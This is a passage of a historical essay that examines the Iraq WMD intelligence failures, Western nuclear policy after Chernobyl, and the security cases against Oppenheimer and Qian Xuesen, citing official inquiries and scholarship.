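By late November the Taliban had lost Kabul, and Rumsfeld met Franks to discuss removing the Iraqi government. The National Security Archive's *The Iraq War* describes Rumsfeld's talking points for November 27, which began with "Focus on WMD." The archive, a private group that publishes declassified documents, plausibly interprets this as a search for a justification, though a planner who sincerely feared the weapons could have written the same words. Bush named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" on January 29, 2002, and Franks briefed Rumsfeld on a revised invasion plan three days later, according to the archive. Pfiffner observes in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq* that Bush never held a formal meeting of his cabinet or National Security Council on whether to go to war.

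The public campaign began in August 2002, when Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' group that there was no doubt Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. In October Congress authorized the use of force by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Many who voted yes gave the nuclear threat as a main reason. Congress repealed the authorization in 2025.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. On March 7, 2003, their chief, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq was now cooperating actively and that disarming it would take months. The invasion began on March 20.

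### An estimate in three weeks

The intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, although in December 2000 they had produced a less formal assessment called *Iraq: Steadily Pursuing WMD Capabilities*. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's later report, says that senators asked for an estimate in September 2002, when the debate about war was already under way. The agencies finished it in about three weeks. The CIA published a shorter version on October 4, a week before the Senate voted.

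The classified and public versions differ in small but important ways. The agencies opened the classified version, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), with "We judge that" and admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. The CIA left out both in the public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The agencies had also judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, but the public version stated flatly that Baghdad was hiding large portions of them. Kaufmann counts forty caveats and dissents that the administration kept secret until July 2003.

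Members of Congress could have read the classified text, but few did. Staff who kept the copies reportedly counted no more than six senators and a handful of representatives who read past the summary. According to *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, neither Bush nor Rice read the whole estimate at the time. Senators could also have read a CIA letter to Congress that *The New York Times* printed on October 9. In it, the agency said that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States or help terrorists do so unless he thought an invasion was coming.

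### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a high-strength aluminum that UN rules barred it from importing. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it fast inside strong, light tubes called rotors. That April, five months before the attacks, CIA analysts concluded that the tubes Iraq wanted had little use except in enrichment. Experts at the Energy Department, who knew far more about centrifuges, disagreed almost at once. The tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to make good rotors, but they closely matched the bodies of an artillery rocket that Iraq had been making for years.

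Most agencies sided with the CIA in the October estimate. The Energy Department dissented on the tubes but agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims. It pointed out that the tubes were central to the argument for a revived program, and declined to forecast when Iraq would complete work that the bureau did not see happening. (Kaufmann lists the CIA among the doubters, but the Senate's investigators found that it was the main advocate of the centrifuge theory.)

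The public heard a more confident account. On September 8, 2002, Rice said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs." The CIA acknowledged in its public paper that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not reveal that these included the government's leading centrifuge experts, so readers could not tell how much weight to give the disagreement. Powell also mentioned the dispute when he presented the case for war to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, but argued that the tubes were for centrifuges.

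The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Iraq's nuclear sites, settled most of the question before the war. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on March 7 that it was highly unlikely Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges, and that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Cheney replied on March 16 that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong."

### Curveball

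"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He said he had helped build laboratories on trucks that could make biological weapons while evading inspectors. German intelligence would not let the CIA question him and passed on summaries of what he said. American analysts therefore had about a hundred detailed reports from a man almost none of their colleagues had met.

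In the late 1990s, US intelligence agencies thought that Iraq could have biological weapons, and in October 2002 they stated that it did. The Silberman-Robb commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, found that a claim about mobile laboratories was instrumental in this change, and that the agencies had based the claim primarily on a source code-named Curveball.

No agency dissented from this claim in the estimate. Doubts about Curveball himself circulated mainly among the officers who handled sources. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said that a German official had warned him in late 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller said he passed on the warning, but CIA Director George Tenet and his deputy denied receiving it. The analysts also cited a second defector as confirmation, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled him a fabricator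 months earlier.

At the Security Council, Powell described the laboratories as if he had firm eyewitness evidence and showed drawings of the trucks. According to the National Security Archive, both major American inquiries traced this part of his speech mainly to Curveball. After the invasion, American troops found two trailers, which the CIA said in May 2003 were mobile weapons plants. Inspectors later concluded that the trailers were for making hydrogen for weather balloons. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

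A senator who read the classified estimate carefully could have learned that experts disagreed about the tubes, but would have found no sign that the evidence for the laboratories was weak. Secrecy about sources hid this weakness even from many people cleared to read the conclusions, much as the RAND analysts of the 1950s had not known how little evidence supported the missile estimates.

### What the inquiries found

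The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion. In January 2004, David Kay, its first leader, said of the weapons, "I don't think they existed." In its final report that autumn, under Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons program by about 1996. It also found that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once UN sanctions ended, and that he had wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons.

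In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a report of more than 500 pages on the intelligence agencies' work. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the intelligence behind them. The committee blamed groupthink and poor management, and it found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions. *The Senate Intelligence Report* (Carafano, 2004), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, emphasized the lack of evidence of pressure, but several Democrats on the committee disputed that finding. The committee postponed until after the 2004 election the question of how officials had used the intelligence.

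The Silberman-Robb commission, formally the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction (2005), told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found no case in which political pressure had changed an analyst's judgment, although it conceded that the atmosphere had not encouraged skepticism. The Washington Times went too far in reporting this as a finding that the administration had not distorted the evidence, because the commission's members, as they wrote, "were not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*).

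The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) concluded that Saddam had distrusted al-Qaeda and refused its requests for help. In June 2008 the committee published a comparison of officials' speeches with the intelligence they had at the time. It found that statements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had generally matched the agencies' reports, although officials had left out disagreements about the nuclear intelligence. But the intelligence had not supported claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and it had contradicted suggestions that Saddam was ready to give terrorists weapons to use against the United States. The committee approved the 2008 report by 10 votes to 5, with two Republicans joining the Democrats.

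### Who Americans thought was responsible

Most Americans had suspected Saddam long before the campaign for war, though poll results varied widely with the wording of the question. The table includes a February 2003 poll by the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), a research group at the University of Maryland.

| Date | Pollster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13, 2001 | *Time* and CNN | How likely is it that Saddam was personally involved in the attacks? | 78% very or somewhat likely |
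| August 2002 | Gallup | Was he personally involved, or not? | 53% yes |
| October 2002 | Pew | Did he help the September 11 terrorists, or was he not involved? | 66% helped |
| February 2003 | PIPA | Which description best fits Iraq's relationship with al-Qaeda? | 20% "directly involved in 9/11"; 56% "working closely with Al Qaeda" |
| March 2003 | *The New York Times* and CBS | Was he personally involved? | 45% yes |
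| August 2003 | *The Washington Post* | How likely is it that he was personally involved? | 69% very or somewhat likely |
| Spring 2004 | CBS | Was he personally involved? | 36% yes |

The questions are paraphrased except where quoted. A person who thought Saddam's involvement "somewhat likely" might not have said yes if asked directly whether he was involved. In the PIPA poll, which let people choose a looser connection, only a fifth of respondents blamed Iraq directly for the attacks.

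Two days after the September 11 attacks, 78 percent of Americans already thought Saddam Hussein was likely involved. Kaufmann attributes the belief in his involvement to speeches in which officials mentioned Saddam and September 11 close together without quite saying that he was responsible. In his 2003 State of the Union address, for example, Bush asked listeners to imagine the hijackers "armed by Saddam Hussein." Cheney went further and repeated a story that Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague, after the FBI and CIA had concluded that the meeting had not happened. These statements came too late to have created the suspicion, but they may well have sustained it.

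The campaign probably had more effect on support for war. In the polls Kaufmann collected, the share of Americans who favored invading Iraq fell from 74 percent in November 2001 to about 50 percent in August 2002, then rose to 66 percent by March 2003.

### Three explanations

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who also reviewed the failure for the CIA, thought the analysts had mostly made an honest mistake. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2011) argues that they interpreted ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believed about Saddam, who had used chemical weapons, hidden programs from inspectors and obstructed their work for years. His behavior made little sense if he had nothing left to hide. Analysts should have been much less certain and looked harder for other explanations, but in Jervis's view no responsible analyst could have concluded that the programs had ended.

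The dates support him, since the CIA adopted its theory of the tubes before September 11 and Curveball had told most of his story by then. The agencies also resisted on the subject where officials pushed hardest, the supposed alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda. If pressure alone had produced the errors about weapons, it should have produced a false estimate about al-Qaeda as well. Kaufmann cites many accounts of pressure, including complaints about Cheney and Wolfowitz, but most came from unnamed officials speaking to reporters.

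However, mistakes in an October estimate cannot explain war plans from the previous November or a public campaign that began in August. Kaufmann explains the campaign better, arguing that officials had settled on removing Saddam and then chose the intelligence that would win support for it. In his account, they changed the question from whether Saddam could threaten his neighbors, which most experts thought the United States could prevent, to whether he would attack Americans, and Congress, the press and independent experts failed to challenge them effectively. The Senate found in 2008 that officials had made claims about al-Qaeda that their own agencies did not support, which is strong evidence for part of his argument.

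Kaufmann's argument is weaker where he implies that officials knew the weapons did not exist. American troops invaded wearing protective suits because their commanders expected chemical attacks. He also leaves open why so many Democrats gave way. Jane Cramer's *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes both presidential power and public fear after September 11 as explanations, and argues that opponents kept quiet because they were afraid of looking unpatriotic. It describes a majority opposition that fell silent early in 2002, well before the vote.

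Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, offer a third explanation, in which leaders could rationally choose war without being sure the weapons existed. In their model, a country decides whether to invest in a weapon that takes time to build, and its rival may not notice in time. With perfect information there is no war, because the rival's threat to attack as soon as work begins deters the country from starting. War becomes more likely as detection gets less reliable and as the feared shift in the balance of power grows relative to the losses expected from fighting.

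In a simpler version of the calculation, a war would do harm C, an undetected Iraqi bomb would do harm L, and p is the chance that Iraq will get one unless the United States invades. War looks worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. If L is ten times C, p has to exceed 10 percent, but if September 11 made L seem a hundred times C, p only has to exceed 1 percent. Wolfowitz reasoned in much this way in his memo of September 17. The theory also helps explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which had a more advanced nuclear program but could have devastated Seoul with artillery.

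This is the best of the three explanations for the timing, because Saddam had been defying inspectors for years before 2001. It explains the last months before the war less well. If doubt was the problem, new information should have mattered, and by March 2003 inspectors had visited more than 140 sites without finding a nuclear program. The political scientist David Lake, in a published exchange with Debs and Monteiro, argued that the administration was absolutely convinced rather than uncertain. They replied that officials could not prove that Iraq had no program and doubted that waiting would help. Their reply is reasonable for biological weapons, which a country can make in small hidden laboratories, but much less convincing for nuclear weapons, which need large fixed plants and were the reason for war that Debs and Monteiro consider most important.

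Lake's second objection is harder to answer. To weigh the danger of waiting against the cost of war, a leader has to estimate that cost, and the administration barely considered what governing Iraq would involve. Debs and Monteiro also concede that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that the weapons were gone, and that their theory cannot explain where such preferences came from. The evidence does not settle whether fear of the weapons was the real motive or a useful argument for a war that some officials wanted anyway. Stieb (2023) reviewed two decades of scholarship and found historians still divided over whether to emphasize security after September 11 or a desire to extend American dominance.

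## Chernobyl and nuclear caution in the West

The danger from Chernobyl was real, unlike Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and Western governments could measure it with their own instruments. Both sides of the Cold War were building reactors, but no Western country responded to the accident by trying to build them faster than the Soviet Union.

The reactor that exploded on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite blocks to slow neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Water in more than 1,600 tubes carries off the heat and absorbs some neutrons. If the water boils away, fewer neutrons are absorbed while the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so the power rises and boils away more water. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so losing it stops the chain reaction, although leftover heat can still melt the fuel.

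The operators were running a safety test that night to find out whether, in a power failure, the spinning turbines could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. According to Reason's *Chernobyl Was a Communist Disaster, Not a Nuclear One* (2026), three earlier attempts had failed. This time the operators let the reactor become unstable, its power surged, and explosions tore the building open. The plant had only a partial version of the thick, nearly leak-tight containment that surrounds most Western reactors.

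Soviet officials waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the accident. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) recount in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that Swedish air monitors detected the radiation and traced it to the Soviet Union. Moscow acknowledged the accident on April 28. Three days later, schoolchildren marched in Kyiv's May Day parade on official orders, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Chernobyl and the price of nuclear hubris*. In the week or so after the accident, rain brought fallout down on Scandinavia, the Alps, Wales and the Scottish Highlands.

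### What Western countries did

Systematic polling from the time is scarce. In a Finnish survey that Makarin and colleagues cite, the share of people who viewed nuclear power positively fell from 35 to 22 percent just after the accident, while the share who viewed it negatively rose from 32 to 44 percent. Finland received fallout, so opinion may have moved less elsewhere.

Italy went furthest. In November 1987 Italians voted on three questions: whether to repeal the national government's power to choose nuclear sites when local authorities did not, end payments to towns that hosted nuclear or coal plants, and bar the state electricity company from nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing existing plants. Turnout was about 65 percent, and about 80 percent of voters supported the first two repeals, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear Power No Thanks*.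 The third won 72 percent, according to the Italian website Certifico.

The government treated the referendum as a rejection of the whole program, although a national energy conference that year had generally favored continuing it. It closed one plant that December, stopped work on another, and permanently shut the last two operating reactors in 1990, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*. But Italian support for nuclear power had been weakening before the accident. Two weeks before Chernobyl, an anti-nuclear motion won almost half the votes at the Communist Party's congress. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) raises the possibility that politicians used the referendum to get out of a program they already knew was in serious trouble.

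In West Germany, Chernobyl affected government institutions and party policy more than the power stations themselves. Chancellor Helmut Kohl, who supported nuclear power, created a federal environment ministry responsible for reactor safety in June 1986. In August the Social Democrats, who had backed nuclear power when they governed, voted to phase it out within ten years. But they were in opposition, and utilities kept opening reactors until 1989.

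Sweden had decided after a 1980 referendum to give up nuclear power by 2010. After Chernobyl, its parliament voted to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it dropped that deadline in 1991. The Greens entered parliament in 1988. They did better in places with more fallout, even after accounting for local views on nuclear power before the accident.

**Britain** restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms with more than 4 million sheep, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. Margaret Thatcher's government still approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in March 1987. It dropped its plans for more reactors in 1989, largely because preparing to privatize the electricity industry had revealed how much they would cost.

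France had 43 reactors in 1985 and nearly 60 by the end of the century. Most of the added reactors were ones it had already ordered, and its new orders slowed because it had more generating capacity than it needed.

**The United States** had few reactor projects left to stop by the time of Chernobyl. Utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and they eventually canceled every one they had ordered after 1973. The plants that opened in the late 1980s had all been ordered by then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not pause licensing after Chernobyl, and in late spring 1986 it voted 4 to 0 to let a new plant in South Carolina run at full power. States had more effect. That September Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to submit evacuation plans for Seabrook, a nearly finished plant just across the New Hampshire border.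 Seabrook did not begin commercial operation until 1990.

### How many reactors did Chernobyl prevent?

To estimate the effect, Makarin and colleagues compared the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after the accident, using the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant. Growth fell by about 0.3 reactors per country per year. The 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 had 294 of the world's 363 reactors that year. Their growth fell by about 0.7 reactors per year, or by 1.0 to 1.2 after adjustment for national income or earlier trends. In the other countries, growth did not fall in the simplest comparison but fell by about 0.3 in the adjusted ones.

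Multiplying 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors. The researchers then used satellite measurements of air pollution near nuclear plants to estimate the health effects of burning fossil fuels instead. Their estimate was 318 million lost years of life worldwide, though they warn against taking the number literally.

The warning is justified because every country experienced the accident in the same year, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate Chernobyl's effect from that of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s. To calculate the total, the researchers also assumed that the earlier growth would have continued for 38 years. They then multiplied the number of missing reactors by a health benefit estimated per plant, although many plants have several reactors. If each plant had two of the missing reactors, the same method would give about 159 million years.

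The timing is a bigger problem, because the study counts reactors in operation, which typically reflect orders placed a decade earlier. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a favorable discussion on an economics blog, calls it surprising that Three Mile Island had so little effect on construction. The lag probably explains much of this, since utilities had ordered the plants that opened in the early 1980s long before the 1979 accident. For the same reason, a sudden drop in 1986 cannot be due to Chernobyl discouraging new orders. Delays to unfinished plants like Seabrook could have caused it, and an earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, did attribute the slowdown to longer delays in democracies. But the collapse in orders during the 1970s could also have caused the drop.

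The study has better evidence on who used the accident, because it compares people within the same country. In Britain, the miners' unions had lost a bitter strike a year before Chernobyl, and the government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. After the accident, members of Parliament sponsored by those unions began to make more anti-nuclear speeches than other members, about one extra speech each every eight months, when the average member made one every four years. They did not speak more about health or nuclear weapons, and members sponsored by other unions showed no similar change, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation.

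In the United States, campaign donations from fossil fuel companies rose by about 40 percent relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, mostly because more of the companies gave. Members of Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money, but only after the accident. The companies may have changed votes or rewarded members who were already changing their minds. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising also printed more anti-nuclear articles after Chernobyl, although the companies did not then buy noticeably more advertisements.

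Makarin and colleagues add that caution also created a safety risk, since democracies kept old reactors running instead of replacing them with better designs. They estimate that accident risk rises as reactors age. Yet *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents, found that their rate dropped significantly after Chernobyl, though the danger of a rare, extremely costly one remained. Better operation may have offset some of the effects of age.

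### Were Western reactors different?

In autumn 1986 Carl Walske, who headed the American nuclear industry's trade association, argued that American reactors were too different from the RBMK to justify new rules. In *Lessons of Chernobyl*, he added that the United States had probably learned most of the relevant lessons from Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implications of the accident at Chernobyl for safety regulation*, published in 1989, also concluded that American rules did not need to change.

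The defense is sound for the RBMK's runaway power surge but less reassuring about other accidents. Lyman (2026), in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, points to the three meltdowns at Fukushima, whose reactors were of the common Western type. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry. He also notes that Soviet reviewers left the worst accidents out of their safety analysis, apparently because they considered them too unlikely. He sees similar reasoning in the NRC's March 2026 permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming that lacks a conventional containment structure.

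The usual defense of American reactors did not apply to the N Reactor at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, the only reactor in the country that used both graphite and cooling water in the way Chernobyl had. It made about 20 percent of the country's plutonium for nuclear weapons, and its steam was sold to generate electricity. The table draws on GAO's *Comparison of DOE's Hanford N-Reactor With the Chernobyl Reactor* (1986) and on the findings of outside experts who reviewed the N Reactor later that year.

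| | Chernobyl Unit 4 | N Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| First operated | 1983 | 1963 |
| Power when the cooling water gets hotter | Tends to rise | Tends to fall |
| Separate cooling system for the graphite | No | Yes |
| Backup shutdown system that works by gravity | Apparently not | Yes |
| Equipment to monitor and control hydrogen | Yes | No |
| Pressure the building could withstand, above normal air pressure | 26 pounds per square inch | 5 pounds per square inch |

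A modern American commercial plant could withstand about 50. The N Reactor was also three years past its expected life.

The Energy Department, which owned the reactor, at first insisted that it was safe to run without changes, and the department's own reviewers recommended nothing drastic. In July 1986 the House rejected a proposal to shut it down until the reviews were complete. The department then hired six outside experts. Physics Today's *DOE shuts N-Reactor for safety repairs but fears persist* reports that they worked separately to avoid the public meetings legally required of an advisory committee. They agreed that an accident like Chernobyl was impossible or implausible there. But all six warned that the department had not properly assessed the danger of a hydrogen explosion, and two wanted the reactor closed permanently unless national security required its plutonium.

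In December 1986 the department announced a six-month shutdown for repairs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*, Under Secretary Joseph Salgado ruled out a permanent shutdown on national security grounds. He also rejected a permanent body of independent overseers and a containment dome, which he said was too expensive for an old reactor. The NRC had no authority over the government's weapons reactors, so the department still oversaw its own reactors.

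The N Reactor never restarted. By early 1988 a $70 million overhaul was almost finished, but the Los Angeles Times' *$70-Million Overhaul of Nuclear Reactor Nearly Done* reported that the department now preferred to mothball the reactor to save money. The country had large plutonium reserves, and a new arms treaty with Moscow would free more from old warheads. The department put the reactor on standby that year and stopped preserving it in 1991. Chernobyl led officials to look for dangers they had neglected, but the reactor stayed closed mainly because they no longer needed its plutonium.

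### Agreements with Moscow

Western governments worked with the Soviet Union after the accident rather than trying to exploit it by shutting the country out. In August 1986 about 600 experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, where a Soviet delegation presented its data on what had gone wrong. A month later the agency's members adopted two conventions. The first, an obvious response to Moscow's silence, requires governments to promptly report any nuclear accident that could send radiation across a border. The second commits countries to help one another in a radiological emergency.

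After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to share information about problems at their plants, and in 1986 they invited the Soviets to join it, subject to Washington's approval. In May 1989 the companies and state enterprises that ran reactors around the world met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants. They keep the detailed findings confidential, which encourages candor but prevents outsiders from checking them.

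The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It commits countries to maintain an independent regulator and to submit reports for other members to criticize, but it has no compulsory inspections or penalties. It also covers only civilian power plants, so it would not have applied to the N Reactor's work for the weapons program.

### Why caution and not a race?

The Chernobyl accident gave the West neither an enemy to punish, as September 11 did, nor a Soviet achievement to match, as Sputnik did. The lack of hostile intent is probably why nobody proposed a race, but it cannot explain the caution, because Westerners could have blamed communism for the accident, as Reason does, and kept building reactors.

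Fallout made the accident a domestic issue for Swedish voters and Welsh sheep farmers. But eastern France also received fallout, and France still finished its reactors. The United States received very little and started no new reactors for decades. At Hanford, it mattered that the reactor was similar to Chernobyl's. Britain also had many graphite reactors and kept them running, but they used gas as a coolant and so lacked the RBMK's most dangerous flaw.

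Organized opposition explains more of the differences between countries. Movements in Italy, Sweden and West Germany had opposed nuclear power before 1986, and Austrian voters had narrowly rejected a completed plant in 1978. When Chernobyl opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, these groups already had a solution to propose. In France the main parties, including the Communists, supported nuclear power, and opponents had few allies who could stop it.

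Weak demand was probably at least as important, above all in the United States. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that in 1974 federal planners expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 could have met its average demand that year. Construction costs had also been climbing in seven countries since about 1967, after falling until then, according to *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (2017). Opposition and demand are hard to separate, because protests and changing rules delayed plants and made them more expensive. Still, a utility that did not need another reactor lost little by not ordering one. Demand can also return. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) describes how another foreign shock, the Iran war, is now making nuclear power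 more attractive.

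## Scientists under suspicion, from Oppenheimer to the China Initiative

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan. In a memorandum dated September 20, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later. The following January, Klaus Fuchs confessed to passing bomb secrets to Moscow.

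The test strengthened the case for building a much larger bomb, and the confession gave the government a reason to scrutinize its own scientists more closely. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, opposed the larger bomb and later came under suspicion.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

A hydrogen bomb, or "Super," uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy forms of hydrogen. Los Alamos had studied the idea since the war but given it little priority. After the Soviet test, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence campaigned for a crash program, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its scientific advisers, whom Oppenheimer chaired, what to do.

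The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present supported such an effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb "should never be produced," because it might become a weapon of genocide and because American atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The committee still supported atomic weapons, and in the same report it asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield.

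The five AEC commissioners split three to two against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, according to their chairman's memorandum to Truman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). The minority, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, who voted with the majority, pointed out that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go full speed.

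On January 31, 1950, Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project in a seven-minute meeting. He announced it that day and secretly ordered officials to release nothing more about it without his approval. The AEC then barred its employees and consultants from discussing even the unclassified technical aspects of the weapon. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that Truman learned of Fuchs's confession the next day, so it cannot have caused the January decision. The confession and a bleak military assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve did contribute to a second, secret order on March 10, when Truman endorsed preparations for production before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

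The public was less eager than the government. At the end of January, Americans split 48 to 45 percent on whether to build the bomb or seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 percent wanted to seek an agreement first, though most expected the attempt to fail.

Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had helped the Soviets much with the Super, since Los Alamos had little useful information to give. He was probably right, because the design Fuchs knew did not work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York later judged the committee's advice basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. If Sakharov was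 right, waiting would not have prevented a Soviet bomb, but it might still have done the United States little harm.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

In November 1953 William Borden, a former senior aide to the congressional atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. The AEC, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December. Most of the charges in the suspension letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953), concerned communist friends, relatives and organizations. The most serious involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had approached Oppenheimer during the war about passing information to the Soviets. Nothing came of the approach, but Oppenheimer took months to report it and at first concealed who was involved.

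The last charge, which was about policy, accused Oppenheimer of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, persuading other scientists not to work on it, and slowing its development.

There is good evidence that this charge was the new part of the case against Oppenheimer. The AEC had reviewed the older material in 1947 and cleared him. Walter Whitman, who had examined his file for the Defense Department in 1953, testified that it contained everything in the letter except the hydrogen bomb item, and that he had recommended Oppenheimer without reservation. An executive order of April 1953 had also changed the rules, requiring the government to suspend anyone whose employment might not be "clearly consistent" with national security. General Leslie Groves, who had chosen Oppenheimer for Los Alamos, said he would be amazed if Oppenheimer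 ever knowingly committed a disloyal act, but that, as he read the Atomic Energy Act, he would not clear him now.

The hearing, held in secret in April and May 1954, resembled a trial but lacked a trial's protections. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, who lacked clearance to see the classified documents that Roger Robb, the AEC's counsel, used against him. Robb's questioning about the hydrogen bomb was still effective. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he read out the line about never producing the weapon and asked whether it opposed only a crash program. Oppenheimer had to concede that it "opposed the program." His opposition had been legitimate advice, but his earlier attempts to make it sound narrower hurt his credibility.

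Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer loyal but would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands. He was in the minority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) reported that of 38 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife, 30 said he was not a security risk and five said he was.

The three-member board unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. One of the majority's four grounds was that his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program had been "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future work. The dissenter, Ward Evans, saw no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered work on the bomb, according to Time's *A Matter of Character*. On June 29 the AEC upheld the result by 4 to 1, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The majority relied on his associations and "fundamental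 defects" of character, and said it had not relied on his views about the bomb. Thomas Murray, who voted against him, wrote in the commission's opinions that sincere moral opposition to a policy "need not make a man a security risk."

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not formally punish Oppenheimer for his advice, but it used that advice to bring a security case against him. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision to revoke his clearance because the AEC had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance.

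### Qian Xuesen and Wen Ho Lee

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the Air Force during the war. In June 1950 the government revoked his clearance after the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China that summer, officials seized his papers and detained him for two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his technical knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in 1955, during negotiations with China over American prisoners.

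From 1956 Qian led the organization that built China's first ballistic missiles. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the Navy, called expelling him "the stupidest thing this country ever did." China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since it also had Soviet missiles to copy and, until 1960, Soviet engineers to teach it. He also might not have stayed in America for good. Kimball's judgment is still easy to share, because no one ever produced solid evidence that Qian was a spy, and the government lost his skills to a rival by expelling him.

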